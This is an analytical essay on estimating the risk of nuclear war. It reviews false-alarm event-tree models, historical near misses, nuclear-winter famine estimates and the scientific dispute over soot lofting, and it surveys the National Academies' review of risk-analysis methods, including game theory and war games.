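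For these reasons, Barrett and colleagues count an ordinary display conference as a serious warning in a crisis if the staff cannot resolve it in time. The chance of that is

exp(−w/y),

where w is the time available for a decision and y is the average time it takes to resolve an alarm, about 3.5 minutes. If Russia detects what looks like an intercontinental missile during a crisis, its leaders have about 16 minutes, and the chance that the alarm is still unresolved is about 1%. If the missile seems to come from a submarine near the coast, they have practically no time, and the chance is close to 100%. At the average rate for 1977–83, a three-week crisis would bring about eight display conferences in each country.

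The assumed frequency and length of crises give an average of only 14 hours of crisis a year, but those hours account for about half of the estimated risk.

### The estimates

Barrett and colleagues calculated the yearly chance of inadvertent war twice, once assuming leaders could launch at any time and once assuming they would believe an alarm only during a crisis.

| Yearly chance of inadvertent war | Launch possible at any time | Launch only in a crisis |
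|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of the simulated cases have very high risks. Restricting launches to crises cuts the median by two thirds and the bottom of the interval by a factor of twenty, but barely changes the top. Someone who is sure that no president would launch outside a crisis should therefore lower the estimate somewhat, but still can't rule out an annual risk of several percent. The intervals cover uncertainty about the inputs, but not about whether the tree is right.

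The paper checks its estimates in two ways, but neither test is demanding. Its mean estimates are below about 8% a year, the 95% upper bound implied by 37 years without an inadvertent war. Its median of 0.9% a year is also close to the 1% in Hellman's later work. But the paper takes its frequency of crises from Hellman, and his 1% covers every route to nuclear war, not just false alarms. If both figures were right, false alarms would account for nearly all the risk.

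An older calculation from the same alarm data gave a far lower figure. Barbara Marsh, whose 1985 study at the Naval Postgraduate School introduced the alarm counts, calculated how often a false radar alarm and a false satellite alarm would coincide. According to Baum, the data suggested one false alarm a year, and a second had to occur within the 27 minutes a Soviet intercontinental missile would take to arrive. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance is 27/525,600, or about once in 20,000 years.

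Marsh's figure holds only if the two alarms are independent, but a real rocket, such as the Norwegian one, can show up on both satellites and radar. Reactor safety analysis has the same common-cause problem. Her calculation is best read as an estimate of the risk from one kind of coincidence. It is not evidence that the total risk from false alarms is that small.

### Lower alert levels and more distant submarines

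The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for calculating totals, since many of the doubtful inputs affect every option alike. Barrett and colleagues used it to test two remedies. In the first, a country keeps its missile submarines far from the other's coast, which gives the other side's leaders more time to resolve an alarm. In the second, proposed by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, a country secretly lowers its alert level half the time.

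| Median yearly chance of inadvertent war | Launch possible at any time | Launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The results for lower alert follow almost directly from the assumption that a false alarm cannot lead to a launch while the alert is low. Under that assumption, halving the time on high alert must roughly halve the risk. The submarine results are more informative, because they come from the link between decision time and unresolved alarms. However, they depend on each country believing that the other's submarines have moved, which would be hard to verify.

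Neither remedy is free. Governments keep missiles on high alert so that an enemy cannot expect to destroy them in a surprise attack, and GCRI warns that analysts must examine the effect on deliberate war before recommending either measure. Baum writes the trade-off as

λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F.

Here λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that might provoke a deliberate first strike, and P_T is the chance that one does. λ_F is the rate at which a state falsely believes it is under nuclear attack, and P_F is the chance that it then launches. Lowering alert levels should reduce λ_F P_F but may increase λ_T P_T.

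The model allows a rough break-even calculation. If both countries lower their alert half the time, the median annual risk of inadvertent war falls by 0.4 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a deliberate first strike is 0.2% a year. Lowering the alert would have to more than triple that risk to make matters worse. If inadvertent war is much less likely than the model suggests, a small loss of deterrence would be enough to outweigh the benefit.

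In a later paper for the research organisation RAND, *False Alarms, True Dangers* (2016), Barrett suggested that the United States consider visible changes to its forces that would make them less of a threat to Russia's ability to retaliate, according to a summary by GCRI (2020). He also advised against further work on electromagnetic-pulse weapons that could seem aimed at Russian command systems.

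### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) extended the tree from false alarms between two countries to all nuclear-armed states and every important route to war they could identify. They described 14 scenarios and collected 60 related historical incidents, one of which, the Second World War, became a nuclear war.

| How the war starts | Scenarios | Incidents |
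|---|---|---|
| A state knowingly strikes first | six: a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis, each escalating intentionally or inadvertently | 34 |
| A state mistakes some other nuclear explosion for an attack by a rival | four: an unauthorised detonation, a bomb built by a non-state group, an accident at home, an accident abroad | 11 |
| A state believes a false alarm | four: a military exercise, a non-military event, human error, a technical fault | 15 |

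Inadvertent escalation here means that events raise the pressure to use nuclear weapons although neither side wants that. For example, NATO ships hunting submarines in a conventional war might have unintentionally threatened Soviet nuclear forces. The 2013 tree covers the bottom row for two countries and nuclear terrorism that one blames on the other. Terrorism added little to its estimates.

An incident from March 1980 fits both trees. The Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as a training exercise. Data from an American early-warning sensor suggested that one of them was heading for the United States, and officials called a Threat Assessment Conference. In the 2018 tree, the path runs from "false belief of nuclear attack" to "false alarm", then to "event looks like nuclear attack", because the missiles were real, and ends at "military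 exercise". In the 2013 tree, the incident is an alarm in calm times that led to the second conference but went no further. It counts toward both the number of serious alarms and the number that never reached the president.

Other incidents are harder to classify. Baum and colleagues list the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed American bomber at Thule in Greenland under accidents on home soil, although Greenland is Danish. They give the Cuban missile crisis its own entry and list at least four events within it separately, including one in which a bear intruded at a base in Minnesota and nuclear bombers in Wisconsin were sent towards the runway. Hellman counted the whole crisis as one incident. The number of incidents per year therefore depends on what counts as one incident. Baum and colleagues add that they searched some categories more thoroughly than others and probably found more of the American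 cases.

They did not estimate the probability of nuclear war. That would require estimating how close each incident came to war, which they thought would involve too much guesswork.

### Near misses as evidence of danger or of safety

Historians and analysts disagree about how close these incidents came to nuclear war. Baum cites Patricia Lewis and colleagues (2014), who judge that many came close, and Bruno Tertrais (2017), who denies that any incident since 1945 did.

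The two sides interpret the same accident differently. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. Five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed. According to a declassified report cited in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*, a single low-voltage switch prevented a catastrophe. One side takes this as evidence that safeguards fail in quick succession and that luck prevented the catastrophe, while the other takes it as evidence of why engineers fit several safety devices.

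If the devices failed independently and each had only a small chance of failing, losing five in one crash would be almost impossible, so the crash probably disabled several together. This supports the alarmed reading of this case, because a slightly different crash might have disabled the sixth as well.

The false alarm of 1960 better supports the optimists. A new radar system in Greenland mistook the rising moon for Soviet missiles and reported an attack with "99.9 percent certainty". The officers concluded that the alarm was false because NORAD had no other evidence of an attack and the Soviet leader was visiting New York. They had several independent reasons for doubt, and some of these would have applied on any other day.

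For some incidents, even the facts are disputed. By one account, Vasili Arkhipov, second captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba, vetoed the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov helped calm the captain but that the crew never came close to an intentional launch.

The alarm counts give the optimists strong evidence that safeguards work at the earliest stage, where failure would matter least. Of the 999 display conferences in seven years, only six led to a threat assessment, so that step filtered out more than 99% of them. None of the six reached the president, but that is a small sample. Even if 39% of such warnings normally went that far, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in six. The only evidence on the leader's own decision is the single case from 1995.

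Finding more near misses in the archives does not necessarily raise the estimated risk. Each one raises the estimated frequency of dangerous incidents, but because it ended peacefully, it also lowers the estimated probability that such an incident leads to war. As with the alarms in calm times, the two effects nearly cancel if the incidents are equally dangerous. New details about a known incident can matter more, for instance if they reveal that it went further up the chain than historians had believed.

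### One count, two estimates

The dataset contains 15 false alarms over the 73 years from 1945 to 2018, or about 0.2 a year. The escalation probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Chance that a false alarm leads to nuclear war | Yearly risk | Risk over a century | Chance that all 15 end peacefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02% | 2% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 19% | 86% |

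The estimates in the two rows differ by a factor of ten, and the historical record hardly helps to choose between them, because under either estimate one would expect all 15 false alarms to end peacefully. The record would favour the lower estimate by twenty to one only after about 330 false alarms without a war, which would take 1,600 years at the rate so far. Even if each false alarm had a 1 in 10 chance of starting a war, all 15 would have ended peacefully about one time in five.

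So the analyst has to estimate the chance of escalation. The statistician Spencer Graves proposed combining a list of incidents with subjective probabilities in this way, and faced the objection that this was "rank speculation". He answered that people who refuse to speculate behave as if the probability were negligible, which he considered an unrealistic speculation of its own. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the lack of a number as a reason to do nothing, but it doesn't help to decide between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. A government could also refuse to pick a number and still repair its warning system.

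## Estimating how many people a nuclear war would kill

Hellman, Barrett and their colleagues estimated how often a nuclear war might start. A risk estimate also needs the harm it would do, and opinions on that differ even more. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, gives the range of published death tolls as "none to Earth's population". Part of that range reflects differences between wars, from one warhead over empty sea, which might kill nobody, to thousands over cities, which would kill hundreds of millions. The rest comes from uncertainty about what would happen afterwards, far from the explosions.

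### From warheads to famine

In the largest estimates most of the victims starve, at the end of a long chain of events:

1. Governments fire a certain number of weapons at certain targets.
2. Blast, heat and radiation kill people nearby, and the heat and blast start fires.
3. The fires turn part of what they burn into soot.
4. Some of the soot rises into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather.
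5. The soot blocks sunlight, which cools the ground and reduces rainfall.
6. Harvests shrink.
7. Governments, traders and households share out the remaining food.
8. People who get too little die.

Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by Congress. Black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot higher in a process called self-lofting.

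The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is a product:

weapons × area burned per weapon × fuel per square metre × share of fuel burned × soot per kilogram burned × share of soot lofted.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 weapons each burn 10 square kilometres of city containing 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre. If half the fuel burns and 2% of what burns becomes soot, the fires produce a million tonnes of soot. The amount reaching the stratosphere would be 800,000 tonnes if 80% of the soot rose that high, and 50,000 tonnes if only 5% did.

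Scientists know most about the direct effects. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, but *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) points out that the military mainly wanted to know what its weapons would do to Soviet targets. It paid less attention to fire, which is hard to predict, and hardly any to the collapse of power, water or financial systems.

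Baum and Barrett's 2018 model of the impacts of nuclear war covers five effects of a detonation, according to GCRI's summary: heat, blast, ionising radiation, the electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics, and human perceptions. The famine chain leaves out the last two, so it doesn't count deaths from a long failure of the electric grid or from a second war over food.

### The estimate of five billion deaths

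Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues (2022) estimated how much hunger six different amounts of soot would cause. They fed the output of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how much food each country would have.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
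|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers a war with attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan and three European countries. In the mildest case, cropland cools by up to 1.5 °C and crop calories fall by 7%. In the worst case, cropland cools by up to 14.8 °C and crop calories fall by about 90% within three to four years.

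The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day and the rest nothing. The other assumptions are that stored food runs out in the first year, international food trade stops, and people eat half of the grain that normally goes to livestock. Under these assumptions, 80% of the 6.7 billion people in the model starve in the worst case. Adding the direct deaths to this figure would count some people twice, because the 6.7 billion includes people whom the bombs would already have killed.

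The ban on trade causes most of the hunger in the smallest war. According to the same model, if trade stopped and harvests stayed normal, about 5% of people, or 350 million, would lack food. The table's figure of 255 million is lower only because people eat some of the animals' grain. If countries shared food evenly, everyone could eat normally after the smallest war. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, everyone could survive if people also ate all the livestock grain and wasted nothing. The figure of 2.5 billion deaths for a war between India and Pakistan is therefore partly a prediction about how governments would behave.

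Sharing food would help much less in the worst case, in which 150 million tonnes of soot would cut the world's food supply by 77%. That would leave about 650 kilocalories a day per person, or enough to keep roughly a third of the population alive. More than four billion people would still starve, so the estimated death toll depends mainly on the assumed amount of soot.

Xia and colleagues left out several ways farmers might adapt, such as hardier crop varieties, greenhouses, and foods that need little sunlight, including mushrooms and protein grown from bacteria. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage from ultraviolet light, and radioactive contamination, which would make the famine worse, and nobody has shown which set of omissions has the larger effect.

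### Would the soot reach the stratosphere?

The smallest scenario in the table comes from *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock et al., 2007), which calculated the climate effects of dropping 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on subtropical cities and found years of cooling and reduced rainfall. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills et al., 2014) simulated a similar war with a newer model. Soot in the stratosphere took 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its original amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier work.

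Both studies assumed that the soot would rise high enough. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated that step by modelling the fireball, the spreading fire and the rising smoke for the same 100 bombs. They worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, and the weather removed it quickly. They found a small cooling, statistically detectable for no more than five years, and no nuclear winter.

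The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, and obtained roughly the same cooling as the earlier studies. The two groups largely agree about how soot affects the climate once it is high up. Their estimates of the amount of soot are also similar, at 3.7 million and 5 million tonnes. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the two groups and explains that they disagree about the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow the bombing of a crowded city.

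A firestorm is a single mass fire whose rising column of hot air draws in wind from all sides. It can carry smoke far higher than a fire that spreads from building to building. Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had produced no firestorm and gave four reasons why its smoke had stayed low. The Los Alamos team responded in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019).

| Objection | Los Alamos reply |
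|---|---|
| The simulated area held too little fuel | New simulations cover a range of fuel loads |
| The wind was too strong | At 2.4 metres a second, it was below the threshold that would prevent a firestorm |
| The model left out the heat that water vapour releases when clouds form, which lifts smoke | This needs more research |
| The simulation was too short | Most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere is emitted early |

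The team conceded that no firestorm had formed, but argued that one was unlikely in the dense cities of India and Pakistan, where most buildings are concrete. It also noted that it had assumed all the burned fuel turned into soot, which overstates the amount.

The missing moisture is the most serious of the four objections, because the team had no answer to it. But moisture could either increase or decrease the amount of soot that stays in the air, because condensing water releases heat that lifts the smoke, while the rain that follows can wash the soot out. The National Academies list this removal by rain among the major unknowns.

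Both groups cite wildfires, which provide some evidence. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere, heated up in the sun, climbed further and stayed for months. This confirms that self-lofting happens. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 250 times less than the smallest scenario in the table, and we can't infer how a concrete city would burn from how a forest does.

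A third team found that either side could be right, depending on the target. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) combined a model of individual smoke plumes with a global climate model. According to a report by ZME Science, the world would cool by 1 to 1.5 °C if the bombs set dense urban areas on fire, and hardly at all if they burned only suburbs. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. This is the most plausible reading of the dispute so far, so nobody can settle the question without knowing what is in the target cities and how it burns.

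The Los Alamos team simulated a war with 100 small bombs in South Asia. The estimate of five billion deaths is for the largest scenario, which has 4,400 warheads, each with more than six times the yield, mostly used on cities elsewhere. If equally little soot rose from those fires, the famine would be far smaller, but the team did not simulate that war, so its results do not refute the estimate.

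### The National Academies' review and the UN panel

The 2025 review contains no modelling of its own and gives no death toll. Its terms of reference excluded radioactive fallout. It examined each step from the use of nuclear weapons to the effects on society, and judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how governments would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond.

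The committee also proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, assuming that countries would fire about half their arsenals. The war behind the five billion figure uses more than twice as many warheads as the largest of these, all on cities, while the committee wanted a realistic mix of urban and other targets. But halving the warheads wouldn't halve the soot. In the table, 500 warheads produce 47 million tonnes, and 4,400 of the same size produce only about three times as much. If 2,000 warheads all hit cities, the soot could still exceed the 47 million tonnes that leave 2.5 billion people without food. The choice of targets and the height of the smoke therefore matter more than the number of warheads.

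The National Academies warn that uncertainty compounds along the chain. Suppose each of five factors in the soot formula could be twice or half its best estimate. If all five estimates are off by that much in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 32. If the errors are independent, some cancel and the typical error is a factor of about 5. But the factors are not fully independent, because more fuel per square metre produces more soot and also a hotter fire, which lifts a larger share of the soot.

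The climate's response isn't proportional to the soot either. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) used a Canadian climate model new to nuclear war research. They started with 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, and more than two thirds of it disappeared within a year. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 million tonnes multiplied the amount that rose above about 15 kilometres by 2.6. Between the sixth and fifteenth years, the world was 0.6 °C colder with the larger amount and less than 0.2 °C colder with the smaller. In the first summer after a small injection, the land warmed slightly. The 150 million tonnes usually assumed for a full-scale war is a convention; their preprint cites a 1990 estimate that such a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc would emit 20 to 290 million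 tonnes.

The committee recommended that several teams run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists do for global warming. The United Nations has also set up a panel, which will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The United Nations last did a comparable study in 1988. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports that the panel has 21 members, including Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos scientist. Its deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, who survived the Nagasaki bombing, told reporters he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. The evidence so far doesn't establish that, and the panel will be more persuasive if it gives a range of death tolls and explains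 the assumptions behind each end.

### How bad is bad enough?

A death toll doesn't tell us whether civilisation would survive. Baum therefore splits the probability of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war into two factors:

P = P₁ × P₂.

P₁ is the probability that the war happens, and P₂ is the probability that its severity, S, is at least S*, the threshold for the collapse of civilisation. Baum uses "existential catastrophe" for any collapse of civilisation. The threshold would have to be higher for a collapse with no recovery.

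Suppose, using invented figures, that a nuclear war has a 70% chance of killing less than a tenth of humanity, a 20% chance of killing between a tenth and a half, and a 10% chance of killing more than half. If civilisation collapses once a tenth of humanity is dead, P₂ is 30%. If it collapses only once half are dead, P₂ is 10%, and if the threshold is 99%, P₂ might be close to zero. With a 0.5% yearly chance of war, the first two thresholds give a yearly risk of collapse of 0.15% and 0.05%. The analyst is unsure of the threshold as well as the death toll, and climate models can't determine the threshold.

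There is very little historical evidence about how many deaths would cause a civilisation to collapse. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century without ending its civilisation, but most survivors lived among the fields that fed them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that modern food, water, energy and financial systems are so tightly linked that even a limited exchange could cause failures far beyond the blast zones. If so, the threshold for collapse may be lower than in the past. But modern societies also have scientific knowledge and far more wealth, which may raise it. No industrial civilisation has collapsed worldwide, so there are no cases to test either argument against.

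The two factors must also refer to the same kind of war. Some estimates of P₁ cover any use of a nuclear weapon, while others cover only a full-scale exchange. Multiplying the chance of a single detonation by the consequences of 4,400 would greatly overstate the risk. The factors are not independent either. Scouras notes that smaller arsenals would reduce the harm of the worst war but might make war more likely, because leaders would fear it less.

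### What the sizes of past wars can add

Another method leaves out the physics and extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who pioneered it in the mid-twentieth century, found that these tolls roughly follow a power law. The chance that a war kills at least x people is then

(m/x)ᵃ,

where m is the size of the smallest war counted and a sets how quickly larger wars become rarer. When a is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite and only the size of the world's population keeps it finite. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset put a at about 0.5 for wars between states since 1823.

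The table shows how much depends on a, for wars that kill at least 10,000 people. The second value is invented for comparison.

| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a war kills at least 10 million | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Chance that it kills at least 1 billion | 0.32% | 0.03% |

On average, a hundred wars would include about three with at least 10 million deaths according to the first column and about one according to the second. That difference is too small to show reliably in the historical record, but the columns differ by a factor of ten for the war that matters here. Distributions with thinner tails can also fit a small number of large wars.

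Researchers disagree about whether great wars have become less likely since 1945. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that they have, but Clauset calculated that the present peace would have to last roughly another century before researchers could confidently distinguish it from chance.

The historical method accounts for the fact that most wars stop early, whereas the physical models take the number of warheads as given. But Clauset's data cover deaths in battle, not famine, and include no nuclear exchange between states with large arsenals. A curve fitted to wars fought mostly with guns and conventional bombs can't be used to estimate how much soot would rise from a burning city. A physical model is therefore better for estimating the largest death tolls, even though its inputs are uncertain.

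### Could nuclear war cause human extinction?

Scouras calls nuclear war a global catastrophic risk that could kill billions and set civilisation back by centuries. He denies that it is an existential one. People have proposed a series of ways in which it could kill everyone, he argues, and none has held up:

- In 1942 physicists on the American bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations showed this to be virtually impossible.
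- In the 1950s the public feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, until scientists learned that its reach and duration were limited.
- In the 1970s and early 1980s the fear was that the loss of the ozone layer would leave survivors exposed to deadly ultraviolet light.
- Since 1983 it has been nuclear winter, which, according to Scouras, few scientists regard as a threat of extinction.

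He suspects that some campaigners exaggerate the danger to strengthen the case for disarmament, and concludes that there is "no credible scenario" in which nobody survives to repopulate the Earth.

Xia and colleagues' results support him on that point. Even in their worst case, more than a billion people have food after two years, and Australia and New Zealand do better than most countries.

Toon's estimates are less reassuring. According to the announcement of his lecture, explosions would kill hundreds of millions of people and fallout about a tenth as many. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could together kill ten times as many people as the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet". The announcement also mentions the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, a physically similar but more extreme shock that wiped out about 75% of known species. *Nuclear war and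 malicious use of AI threaten end of humanity* (Lay, 2026) reports that the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health also believes nuclear conflict could cause human extinction by 2100.

The asteroid impact is weak evidence that nuclear war could cause human extinction, because its shock was larger and humans can store food, fish and move. Scouras's argument also has a gap. Ruling out extinction requires an upper bound on the consequences of nuclear war, but he writes that, given how little we know, the best anyone can do is estimate lower bounds. The failure of three earlier theories is a reason to doubt the fourth, but it gives little reason to dismiss mechanisms that nobody has studied, such as simultaneous famine, epidemics and loss of electricity.

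Scouras also defines an existential risk as one that ends the human race. If a collapse from which humanity never recovers also counts, a nuclear war could be existential even if a billion people survived. They would have to rebuild with damaged infrastructure in a colder world, perhaps while still at war. Extinction looks very unlikely on present evidence, but nobody has good grounds for giving permanent collapse an equally low probability.

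## The National Academies' review of methods for nuclear risk

In his 2008 article, Hellman also proposed that several leading scientific and engineering bodies study how often nuclear deterrence is likely to fail. Scouras credits this proposal with leading to a study that Congress ordered in the defence authorisation act for 2020. The act told the Department of Defense to commission the study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government. Congress asked for a review of methods rather than the estimate of the failure rate that Hellman had wanted. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) contains no risk analysis of its own and gives no probability of nuclear war.

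The 2023 report came from the study's first phase, which used only public information. In the second phase, the committee held classified meetings over seven months, including some at the Pentagon and at Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. It then wrote a classified report and two public versions of it, a short one in 2023 and a longer one, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024).

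### The Johns Hopkins volume

Scouras, who sat on the committee in its first phase, had been discussing Hellman's proposal with him since June 2008. They came to doubt that engineers or security analysts were ready to estimate the risk, and decided that someone should first find out whether the question could be researched. This led to *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the 2021 volume that Scouras edited at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. He writes there that existing estimates differ widely and are all of questionable validity, because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis.

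The volume examines four approaches to estimating the likelihood of nuclear war: historical case studies, expert elicitation, probabilistic risk assessment (in Hellman's chapter) and complex systems theory, which deals with how the parts of a system affect one another. Scouras thinks nuclear policy lacks this last perspective, so governments adopt measures against one danger without seeing how they affect the others. He calls the four approaches complementary, but agreement among them would be weaker confirmation than it seemed, because they share much of their evidence. Historians study the Cuban missile crisis, experts have it in mind when they give their odds, and Hellman takes his rate of major crises from it.

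Scouras also gives a reason to be wary of expert opinion. During the Cold War, American planners worried most about a massive surprise attack, but records released since then suggest that accidents, misunderstandings and false alarms were more likely to lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Experts asked for probabilities in 1975 might well have given the most weight to a surprise attack.

### What each method is good for

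The committee took over Kaplan and Garrick's three questions and added a fourth, about the period in which the events might happen. It sorted the routes to nuclear war into seven overlapping classes:

- preventive, where a state attacks before a rival grows stronger;
- pre-emptive, where it attacks because it expects to be attacked at any moment;
- escalatory, where a smaller conflict grows;
- catalytic, where a third party sets two others against each other;
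- accidental;
- unauthorised;
- misinformed, as in a false alarm.

The National Academies then compared methods that analysts have used, or could use, to study these routes. The main ones are in the table.

| Method | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| First-strike stability analysis | how many weapons each side keeps if it strikes first or second | ignores every reason for war except the balance of forces |
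| Probabilistic risk assessment | the probability of each path to a disaster | analysts must identify the paths and find the probabilities |
| Order-of-magnitude estimates | a rough range for the overall risk | relies on intuition, with little testing so far |
| Game theory | how opponents act when each anticipates the other | requires knowing what the opponent knows, wants and has |
| Adversarial risk analysis | a probability for each move open to an opponent | suits a few well-understood opponents |
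| Agent-based models | what happens when many simulated actors follow set rules | almost no data to check the rules against |
| Network models | the shortest path to a bomb for a state or terrorist group | the number of paths quickly becomes unmanageable |

The third row is the power-of-ten method that Hellman used in 2020. When he presented it to the committee, he started with two absurd figures for the risk of nuclear war: 1% a day, which would leave about a one-in-40 chance of getting through a year without one, and one in a million a year, which he considers clearly too low. He then moved each figure towards the other by factors of ten, and stopped when he could no longer easily rule it out. The committee thought the method deserved further study.

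The committee was more hopeful about narrower questions that engineers can test, such as whether nuclear forces' communications work as intended or how often a border detector misses radioactive material. It also concluded that comparing the risk under different options may help a decision maker more than estimating the total risk.

### An opponent who responds

A government's next move, unlike a valve failure, depends partly on what the other side has done or seems about to do, so assigning it a fixed probability can be badly misleading.

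Suppose, with invented figures, that North Korea has 40 nuclear missiles and a 10% chance of firing them all in a certain crisis. The expected number fired is four. If an American air campaign first destroyed 30 of the missiles and the chance of firing the rest stayed at 10%, the expected number would fall to one. But the National Academies describe a scenario in which North Korea takes such a campaign for the start of an invasion and comes under pressure to use its remaining weapons before it loses them. If the campaign raised the chance of firing to 60%, it would make a nuclear attack six times as likely and raise the expected number of missiles fired from four to six.

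An event tree can represent this if it has a separate probability of firing for each American choice. The committee recommends such conditional probabilities, but they are hard to estimate. North Korea's choice depends on what it expects the United States to do, which depends on what the Americans expect of North Korea. Past behaviour is a poor guide because it was a response to past policies.

India and Pakistan show how long such a chain can become. India could threaten a rapid invasion to deter Pakistan from sponsoring terrorist attacks. Pakistan could threaten to use small nuclear weapons against the invading troops, and India could answer that any nuclear use would bring a full strategic strike. Each threat should make the next step less likely. But if the threats fail and both governments carry them out, a terrorist attack leads to full-scale nuclear war. If an analyst had estimated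 Pakistan's behaviour before India changed its plans, the estimate would be wrong afterwards.

### Games and scenarios

Game theory deals with the problem by working out the opponent's choice from the opponent's aims. For example, a smuggler can bring radioactive material through a large border crossing or a small one, and the government has a single detector that never misses. Material that gets through does 3 units of harm at the large crossing and 1 unit at the small one (again, invented figures). All known attempts have been at the large crossing, so an analyst who treats the past frequency as fixed will keep the detector there permanently. A smuggler who notices this will use the small crossing and do 1 unit of harm.

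Now suppose the government moves the detector at random, placing it at the large crossing a fraction p of the time. The smuggler knows p but not where the detector is today. The expected harm is 3(1 − p) at the large crossing and p at the small one, and the smuggler picks whichever is greater. The government does best when the two are equal, which gives p = 3/4 and an expected harm of 0.75. The calculation now also gives the probability that the smuggler chooses each crossing, which is one in four for the large crossing, where every known attempt took place.

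That answer holds only if the smuggler knows the odds, cares about the same harms as the government and calculates correctly. *Nuclear Deterrence Is Not a Theoretical Game*, an opinion piece in Global Security Review, objects that traditional game theory assumes players who are fully informed, unbiased and unhurried and who take turns, unlike governments in a nuclear crisis. This objection is right about simple models but less persuasive against the whole field, since game theorists have studied players with different information since the 1960s.

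Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption that each side knows what the other wants. The analyst assigns probabilities to the opponent's goals, beliefs and capabilities, works out what the opponent would choose under each combination, and obtains a probability for each possible move. In the missile example, the analyst could arrive at 60% by estimating a 60% chance that North Korea's leaders would mistake an air campaign for an invasion, and concluding that they would fire if they made that mistake. The method makes clear what the figure depends on, but the analyst still needs a basis for estimating the chance of the mistake.

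It also assumes that the opponent has settled preferences to discover. The National Academies cite psychological research showing that people often form their preferences while they are deciding, especially in situations they have never experienced. Emotions can also change how people judge risk. In a nationally representative study, fear raised people's estimates of the risk of terrorism and anger lowered them. A leader's choice after a first nuclear explosion may therefore differ from what that leader would have chosen or predicted a week earlier.

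Scenario methods use people rather than equations to represent an opponent. In a war game, players make decisions and face the consequences. In red teaming, a group tries to think like the adversary and looks for weaknesses to exploit. These exercises can reveal moves that no model included, but the National Academies note that they do not directly produce probabilities. A game usually follows one of many possible paths, and different players might have taken another. The style of play also affects the result. According to a review of RAND's 1950s games, players were more likely to use nuclear weapons when the language was detached and quantitative than when the game included emotional realism and ethical considerations.

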